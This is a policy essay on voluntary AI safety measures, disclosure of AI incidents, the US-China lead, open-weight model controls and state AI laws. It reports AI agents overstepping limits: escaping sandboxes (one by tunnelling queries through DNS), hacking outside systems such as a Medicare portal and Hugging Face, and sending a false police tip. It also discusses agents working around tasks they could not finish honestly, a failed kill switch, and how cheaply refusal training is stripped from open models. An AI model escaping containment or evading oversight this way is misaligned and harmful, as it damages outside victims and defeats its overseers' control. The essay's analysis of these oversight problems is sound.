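1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
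2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the Accord itself creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the Accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks defended it by saying the companies were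 "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

Sacks's defence is stronger than his critics allow. The companies could begin work the next day, while Congress might have needed a year to pass a bill. Huang had said two weeks earlier that he saw no need for new laws, and Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown, yet both endorsed outside audits. The layers are also sensible, and resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee.

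Accounting rules are also backed by law, which specifies how a public company must prepare its accounts and punishes executives who falsify them. The Accord, by contrast, mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators, and nothing obliges them to publish what the evaluators find. In the two-company example, a secret breach carries almost no penalty because customers and recruits never learn of it.

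In the third layer, the auditor has to judge whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company planned a weak test and carried it out faithfully, an auditor could approve the controls without learning whether the model was safe. The regular meetings could solve this by producing a common standard for tests, but until they do, each of the six companies can keep the promise in its own way.

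The second and fourth layers depend on executives who listen. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people doing roughly what the second layer requires, and their warnings did not change what the company did. A board committee that heard the same warnings directly might have helped, if its members had been willing to overrule the chief executive.

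The Accord may gain a little legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely tells investors it has carried out the four layers risks a lawsuit for misleading them. But such a lawsuit would punish only the false statement about safety, and a company could avoid it by saying less.

Since the Accord was signed, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the most visible steps. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and has delayed its next model, while OpenAI has restarted its training under tighter security and proposed common limits. The Accord seems to deserve little credit for these steps, because Anthropic had promised to use outside evaluators 17 days before the signing and OpenAI had tightened its security because of its own accidents.

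### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in less than three months. The first pause began in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and lasted two weeks. On 18 August the company announced better security and monitoring for its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests unreleased models. An agent still escaped from a sandbox on 20 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

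The agent was being tested on information search and was supposed to have no internet access. It found it could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. It sent questions to a public chatbot by hiding them in requests to this service. The damage was slight, but the method was worrying because OpenAI had just spent weeks closing off this kind of escape.

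Some of the safeguards worked, but others did not. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. The agent escaped even though OpenAI's training already penalised models for such escapes.

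OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. It covered the training and evaluation of the newest models and any internal use of them with tools, but ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal. The company also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and planned to begin a new one with more work on alignment. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company announced the restart on 23 October and said it had barred internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

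Constantin quotes Altman and Brockman as later writing that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The claim is credible because idle computers are expensive and the company threw away part of its work. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. A company would not make sacrifices this large just to look responsible.

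But OpenAI stopped both times because something had already gone wrong, and it alone decided when to start again. After the first pause, it judged its systems safe enough to resume, and an agent escaped within weeks. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but would have had no models to finish and could have asked OpenAI to show that the new sandboxes worked before it used them. A company that decides when its own pause ends is also most likely to keep it short when the race is closest, which is when the public would most want an outside check.

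### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Lotz reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) gives the new date as January instead of November, and Anthropic is prepared to wait longer if necessary.

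Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and to replace some outside software with its own code so that its weights are harder to steal, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after incidents in the summer, 北京商报 reported. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

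If Anthropic holds back a finished model, the public may be safer from misuse, but the company can move ahead as fast as before because its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Delaying pretraining postpones the next generation itself. The 14-day waiting period delays the use of a new frontier model in research on future capabilities.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were about 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. A 14-day wait would use up at most a sixth, and probably less, because the company can continue its research with older models. A 90-day wait could use up the whole lead.

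Häggström is right that 14 days is trivial if the aim is to gain time for safety research. Amodei himself presents the rule as an experiment and a small first step, and Landymore notes that Amodei acknowledged how far it falls short of the 60 days he wants in law. The experiment could still be useful by showing whether a company can separate capabilities work from safety work, and whether its staff follow the rule when a better tool is available. Legislators could learn from both results before imposing a longer wait on everyone.

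Part of the six-week delay protects Anthropic's business, because stolen weights would be a disaster for the company as well as for the public. A thief would get for free what Anthropic had spent a fortune to make. Even a company with no interest in safety might have chosen that part of the delay. The work on alignment is better evidence of restraint. So is the timing, since Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new shareholders might have preferred to hear about growth.

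### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

Both companies mostly report on themselves. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Even a long, accurate report can leave out an experiment that went badly.

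His answer is embedded evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators will have permanent access to the company, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that they get a desk, an access badge and a laptop. In November, Amodei wrote that the work with evaluators had begun.

Permanent access allows much more than the six days METR's investigators had at OpenAI in the summer. Evaluators who are on site all year can follow a model from the start of its training and notice when a worrying result disappears from a later draft. They could also check things no outsider can see today, such as whether Anthropic's researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days, or whether the company has quietly decided that the model does not "advance the frontier" and so needs no wait.

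In the two-company example, evaluators raise the chance of catching a company that races, which makes a penalty more effective, but they do not supply the penalty. An evaluator who finds a broken promise at Anthropic can complain to its managers and perhaps to the public, but cannot block a model's release. Anthropic also invited the evaluators and could ask them to leave. Doing so would hurt its reputation, which offers some protection, though the damage would be smaller if its rivals had never let evaluators in.

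Rivals seem to be moving in this direction. The Accord came less than three weeks after Anthropic's promise, and its third layer calls for outside evaluators at all six companies. This is the best evidence so far for a race to the top, because Anthropic went first and others at least agreed to follow. It is not conclusive, since a run of alarming incidents had given every company a reason to look trustworthy. An outside auditor who visits to check controls also sees much less than one with an employee's access.

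### Microsoft's rules for its own models

Microsoft, which is not one of the Accord's six signatories, has written its promises as rules for its models. It published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than break the rules to finish it.

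The last rule addresses what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's agents met tasks they could not complete honestly and looked for a way around them. Most training rewards a model for finishing, so a company that wants models to give up at the right moment has to teach them that honest failure is acceptable. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a rule. In September, OpenAI's agent escaped despite training that penalised escapes.

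In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). He proposed that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task, a precaution that does not depend on good habits.

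A company can limit an AI model's access the way a bank already limits a cashier's. The bank gives the cashier access to one till and not to the vault, records what the cashier does, and requires a second signature for large payments, none of which implies that the cashier is a thief. Likewise, the company doesn't first have to settle whether the model has good aims, which nobody can yet establish reliably. It also has a selfish reason to limit access, since the files and accounts at risk are often its own.

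The approach is limited in practice because a model is only as controllable as the systems around it. OpenAI had a kill switch in September, but it failed when the company needed it. Hundreds of agents can also act within minutes, too fast for a supervisor to follow as they would an employee's work. And a company that restricts its model's access to protect itself may be less careful about what the model does to people outside the company.

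### Incidents that came to light late

Voluntary restraint has looked worst when a model harmed someone outside the company. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

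Anthropic had a similar failure on a smaller scale. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably misled nobody. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". In October Anthropic published an account of its models' unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

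Late detection and late reporting need different remedies. A law requiring companies to warn victims within three days of discovering an incident would stop them from withholding the news, but it would not shorten the weeks that can pass before a company notices the incident. To detect incidents earlier, companies have to read their records sooner, and a regulator could require monitoring that raises an alarm while an agent is still working. OpenAI's 15-minute alarm in September suggests that this is possible, at least for some kinds of escape.

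The companies have also disclosed incidents that nobody else would have found. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests over the summer and reported three in which its models had escaped onto the internet. According to 北京商报, the two companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, so three of the Accord's six signatories have now admitted that their models reached systems they should not have.

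This counts in favour of the companies, but it also shows how much everyone else depends on their honesty. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds gets bad headlines and perhaps a lawsuit, while one that doesn't look appears to have a clean record. This rewards racing alone, because a company can stay silent without penalty while its rivals take the blame. Outsiders can correct this only a little. Kahn reported that in September Transluce AI, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had not commented when he wrote.

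The Accord would not have changed any of these cases by itself. Its four layers send information to a company's managers, auditors and directors, but none gives victims a right to know. Victims need the information most urgently, since they may have to change passwords or warn patients. A duty to tell them would not slow any model down, so it is odd that six companies could agree on board committees but not on a duty to inform victims.

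### How far restraint has gone without a law

| Voluntary step | What prompted it | Length | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Training of its most advanced models |
| OpenAI's second pause | The escape of 20 September | 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal tool use |
| Anthropic's delay | No incident | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model |
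| Anthropic's waiting period | No incident | 14 days for each frontier model | Use of the model in research on future capabilities |

Two leading companies have now voluntarily stopped training, at real expense and faster than any legislature could have acted. In 2023, a sceptic could reasonably have predicted that no leading company ever would. Mowshowitz, who has often criticised Anthropic, credits it with costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture. But he considers that culture inadequate, and writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

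Every step in the table is also shorter than the few months that separate the leading companies. If the remaining safety work were the only thing that determined how long companies held back, some pauses would presumably have lasted longer, since neither company says it has solved its alignment problems. Each company seems instead to have chosen a length based on how much time it thought it could lose without falling too far behind. The steps also may not have been wholly voluntary. Democrats were calling for new restrictions on AI when Amodei announced his company's step, and companies often behave better when they expect a law.

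Anthropic's figures are the clearest guide to what Amodei believes about the race. He thinks the whole industry should wait 60 to 90 days, but his company will wait only 14 days on its own. If a company really gained less by racing alone than by being careful, Anthropic could adopt the longer wait today and expect its rivals to follow. He may want to test a short wait first, but the difference of at least 46 days is hard to explain unless he also expects rivals to use the time to get ahead. OpenAI or Google could prove him too pessimistic by adopting a wait before any law required it.

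## Would controls help China or protect the biggest firms?

A law that applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike would give them less reason to fear one another, but it would not apply to a company in Beijing. Opponents of outside controls therefore say that American limits would let China take the lead. They also say that limits would protect the largest American companies from smaller rivals.

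A rule that delays American AI developers shortens their lead over Chinese developers by the length of the delay, provided it does not slow the Chinese developers too. People who oppose controls for this reason must also believe that a shorter lead is more dangerous than whatever the rule prevents. Zuckerberg, who considers even a two-month lead incredibly valuable, seems to believe both.

### How far ahead American developers are

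In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) put the general gap between open-weight and closed models at about three months on 3 December. He compared the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index that combines many tests. That model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders.

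The gap is wider in hacking. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for earlier open models. GLM-5.2 did better on narrow tasks than on long exercises that resemble a real intrusion.

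These figures compare open models with closed ones. They are a fair substitute for comparing China with the United States only because the best open models are Chinese. Companies in either country could have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic has paused the general release of its newest models, so a comparison of public models may understate the American lead.

The result also depends on the date of the measurement and the choice of test. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

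A score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. With about seven times as much, American companies could run far more agents and experiments even if the two countries' best models were equal.

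### How much of the lead the proposals would use

The table subtracts the main proposed delays from both estimates of the gap, assuming that Chinese developers continue at full speed. The first three delays are Lifland's median projections, and the last is the extra time Amodei hopes to gain.

| Measure | American delay | Lead left from 3 months | Lead left from 6 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, until AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2.5 months | About 5.5 to 6.5 months |
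| 60- to 90-day wait, until the same point | About 2 months | About 1 month | About 4 to 5 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | None: 0.5 to 2 months behind | 1 to 3.5 months |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 12 to 24 months | None: 9 to 21 months behind | None: 5 to 18 months behind |

So the objection is weak against Anthropic's voluntary wait, and it doesn't apply to incident reports or shared evaluations, which barely delay anyone. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model matters even less, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland calculates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The objection is stronger against the proposed legal wait, because an extra year or two would use up the whole lead on either estimate. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could gain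 that time without giving up the lead, but this would be true only if something slowed China as well.

An American slowdown might automatically slow China too, because a developer that learns from its rival's models has less to learn when the rival slows down. American investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models and reproduce their abilities, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If half of Chinese companies' progress came from such copying, a two-month American delay would slow them by about a month, and the American lead would shrink by one month instead of two. Nobody knows the true share. Copying also helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake, so the last row of the table is probably too pessimistic.

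### Whether chip controls can lengthen the lead

Amodei's main answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

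The reasoning is sound in principle. Training and research both need enormous numbers of chips, so if a shortage delays Chinese developers by two months and a waiting period delays American ones by two months, the lead does not change. But although the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, and AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing. The gap might have closed entirely without the restrictions, but they have clearly not produced a lead measured in years.

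Smuggling weakens the controls, as Huang admitted to the Senate. They also benefit Anthropic commercially, and looser rules would benefit Nvidia, so neither company is neutral.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind much of this policy, common among American policymakers, that whichever country first builds something like human-level AI will win. If the greater danger is an accident that harms both countries, a longer lead protects Americans less than they think, because a Chinese system that escaped its makers' control could harm them even if China were behind. Chip controls may also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. Amodei wants to keep them in place during any talks, when the United States could trade them for limits that inspectors can verify. Chinese officials might equally see them as proof that American talk of safety is a way to hold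 China back.

### Signs that China may want limits too

People can fear losing control of AI under any political system, and a ruling party that prizes control has particular reason to. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded in his second essay. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

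That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

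The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders would never consider limits, but it doesn't commit them to any. A hotline lets one government warn another about an accident without restricting what either may build. The planned legislation would be much stronger evidence that China will accept limits if it slowed Chinese frontier training than if it mostly governed what chatbots may tell the public.

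Britain has proposed an AI compact for the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. The G20 is therefore a more natural place for such a bargain than the G7, which does not include China and whose 2027 summit is Gates's deadline for progress.

Any agreement also needs inspection, because the country that cheated would gain the most. This is another reason to prefer Lifland's limits on computing power to promises about a model's abilities. Even under a partial agreement, a two-month American delay would not set the United States back relative to China if China accepted the same delay.

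### How rules can protect large companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. People in this dispute also use the term for large companies asking for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, even before a regulator exists. Amodei acknowledged in September that he had been accused of this for supporting regulation. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion.

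Rules can hurt small companies because many compliance costs are fixed. An auditor who examines a model's safeguards does much the same work whether the model earns millions or billions. Suppose the law requires a $5 million audit, and two companies would each otherwise keep 10 percent of their revenue as profit. The audit would take all the profit of a company with $50 million in revenue, but only 0.1 percent of the profit of a company with $50 billion.

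| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Audit as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 25% |
| Profit before the audit | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Result after the audit | Profit of $1.995 billion | Loss of $3 million |

The large company can easily afford a cost that could close the small one, but it would not necessarily profit from the rule. If it took over all the small company's customers at the same profit margin, it would gain $2 million a year and pay $5 million for its own audit. It would profit only if the rule drove out at least three such rivals, which is possible in a market with many start-ups.

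An exemption for smaller companies removes most of this problem. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and California's 2025 law on frontier models places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under a threshold like California's, the small company in the example would pay nothing. A company that had just passed the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, an inconvenience that would not keep it from competing. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though, because a new laboratory with rich investors could train a frontier model before it sold anything.

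Sacks's complaint about the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is therefore worth taking seriously. As chips improve, a fixed number of arithmetic operations costs less each year, so a limit that covers only the largest companies today could later cover ordinary start-ups. Congress could avoid this by setting the threshold in dollars spent on training, since a company that spends $500 million to train a model can afford a $5 million audit.

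Exemptions do not prevent regulatory capture in the stricter sense, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A government needs experts to judge frontier models, and most of them work for those companies or may hope to. If private firms do the testing, the regulator could at least assign them itself and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, so that a tester would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

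### Which companies want the rules

Positions on AI regulation do not divide neatly by company size. If regulation mainly protected large companies, they should support it and small ones should oppose it. But OpenAI and Meta opposed California's frontier-model bill in 2024, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Huang and Zuckerberg, who run two of the richest companies in the world, opposed a coordinated slowdown in 2026. Andreessen fits the theory better because he invests in start-ups and opposes most controls.

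A company's products predict its position on controls better than its size does. Nvidia sells more chips when everyone builds AI quickly. Meta wants to release open models again, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to closed ones. Suspecting Amodei of self-interest is therefore a weak objection to some of his proposals and a stronger one to others.

A waiting period for significantly more capable models would hold back the leader first and give followers time to catch up, so it would be an unusual request from an incumbent. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down together is more suspect, because companies that stop competing on quality may also stop competing on price. Sacks's remark about a cartel is reasonable on this point, and the risk is a reason for a government to set the limits rather than the companies. Gates's proposed ban on removable safeguards is the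 measure that would most clearly help Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why safeguards come off an open model

Both objections apply to controls on open-weight models. If Congress forbids American companies to publish the weights of powerful models, users may turn to a Chinese model or pay a large American company for a closed one.

Developers teach an open model to refuse requests by training it on examples of refusal. This changes the model's parameters only slightly and does not remove the knowledge it refuses to share, so further training can undo the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

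GLM-5.3 is already good at hacking. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI's researchers found it could break into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the browser's flaws by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. The House committee says an American developer judged the model comparable at such work to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release.

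Open models trail closed ones by roughly five to seven months, so when a company withholds a dangerous model, hospitals and banks have about that long to fix the flaws it can find before criminals can download something similar. South Korean banks seem to have used too little of that time. Over a few days in September and October an intruder broke into several of the largest, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on an open model from DeepSeek.

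CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding applies to the open models of early summer, before GLM-5.3 came out in August.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

American companies have adopted these models anyway. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the results of a seven-month investigation (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

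Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts and the company, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company pays the Chinese developers, and running the models on US servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China.

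Garbarino and Moolenaar still see a danger of dependence. They compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, which is inconvenient but far less disruptive than replacing telephone network equipment. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for the next one. The more worrying risk is that a model might contain faults that ordinary tests miss.

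Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the two chairs want the United States to build its own open-weight models and would bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their position is hard to reconcile with a broad ban on American open releases.

### What a ban on removable safeguards would stop

Gates's ban would cover open-weight models above a threshold, but not closed models or weaker open ones. It would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that published a model from China. Congress could forbid American businesses to host or use that model, but criminals would ignore the rule.

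The ban's value therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Banning Ergo would not stop an attacker who could download Kimi instead, but it would leave Airbnb and DoorDash with fewer American alternatives. Banning the open release of a model as strong as the closed leaders, however, would keep criminals from getting a free model several months ahead of those they can already download. A threshold just above the best model already available would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. It would have to rise whenever a foreign company published something better, so the ban would only delay criminals' access to stronger models, but a few months can matter a great deal to people repairing software.

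The risk of AI being misused in biology could justify stricter controls than the risk of hacking. A software company can send out a patch within days, but a vaccine takes much longer, and delaying a threat is less useful if the world cannot prepare in the meantime.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open models care about more than price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers use a model small enough to run on a phone to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal. None of these users could have rented the models they needed, and no company can withdraw the ones they have.

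These are excellent reasons to protect open models in general, but they are weak objections to Gates's ban, because a speech model or a cassava model would fall far below any sensible threshold. The harder cases involve powerful general models. If such a model is open, outside researchers can study its parameters directly instead of relying on what its developer chooses to show, and businesses can run it without sending confidential data off their own machines. A company selling a closed model also has to keep its prices reasonable if customers can switch to an open one that is nearly as good.

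Openness can help defenders as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is right about defenders like Hugging Face, which employs people who can put a new model to work during an attack. The critic is right about most hospitals, which don't have such staff.

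China could settle part of this dispute by restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which the House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered. An American ban would then be much more effective at keeping advanced models from criminals, because the strongest free alternative would stop improving. But American companies that had built on Chinese models would need replacements, and a strict ban at home would leave them to buy from the same few closed developers.

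## How the dispute has shaped law and elections

Technology leaders can influence a bill by testifying about it, asking for amendments, paying to elect or defeat its sponsors, and issuing warnings that politicians later repeat. Testimony came first, when Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to require licences. Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Senator Richard Durbin then said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Congress passed no licensing law, and the first big fight over a frontier AI bill took place in California in 2024.

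### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

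Anthropic helped change the bill. In July 2024 it told legislators it would support the bill only if they amended it. It objected to penalties before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency for frontier models. In August the legislature dropped the agency and largely limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A fine could still reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. Anthropic then thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

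Musk called the decision difficult but wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, and Hinton and Bengio also supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should handle frontier safety as a matter of national security, and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, which had asked Congress, not the states, for a licensing agency. But Congress was not close to creating one, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no law over a state law.

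Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to large models even for trivial tasks. Both are reasonable criticisms of a threshold based on size, and the second is close to LeCun's view that governments should regulate applications. A year later, however, Newsom signed a law that also starts at 10²⁶ operations. He could evidently accept the threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter.

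### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener built his second attempt, SB 53, around the advice of an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who warn about such risks. It has no shutdown requirement and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

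Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked the state to accept federal or European safety commitments in place of its own rules. The final law partly meets that request by allowing the state to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Legislators also removed a requirement for annual outside audits that would have begun in 2030.

New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, moved in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The agreed version dropped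 the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%, but added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
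| Can it prohibit a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

If a model took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The state laws therefore depend mostly on embarrassment and on the chance that a company that doesn't follow its published plan will have that plan used against it in court.

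SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had no duty to report it. A legislature that wanted such attacks reported would need a broader definition.

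### The fight over preemption

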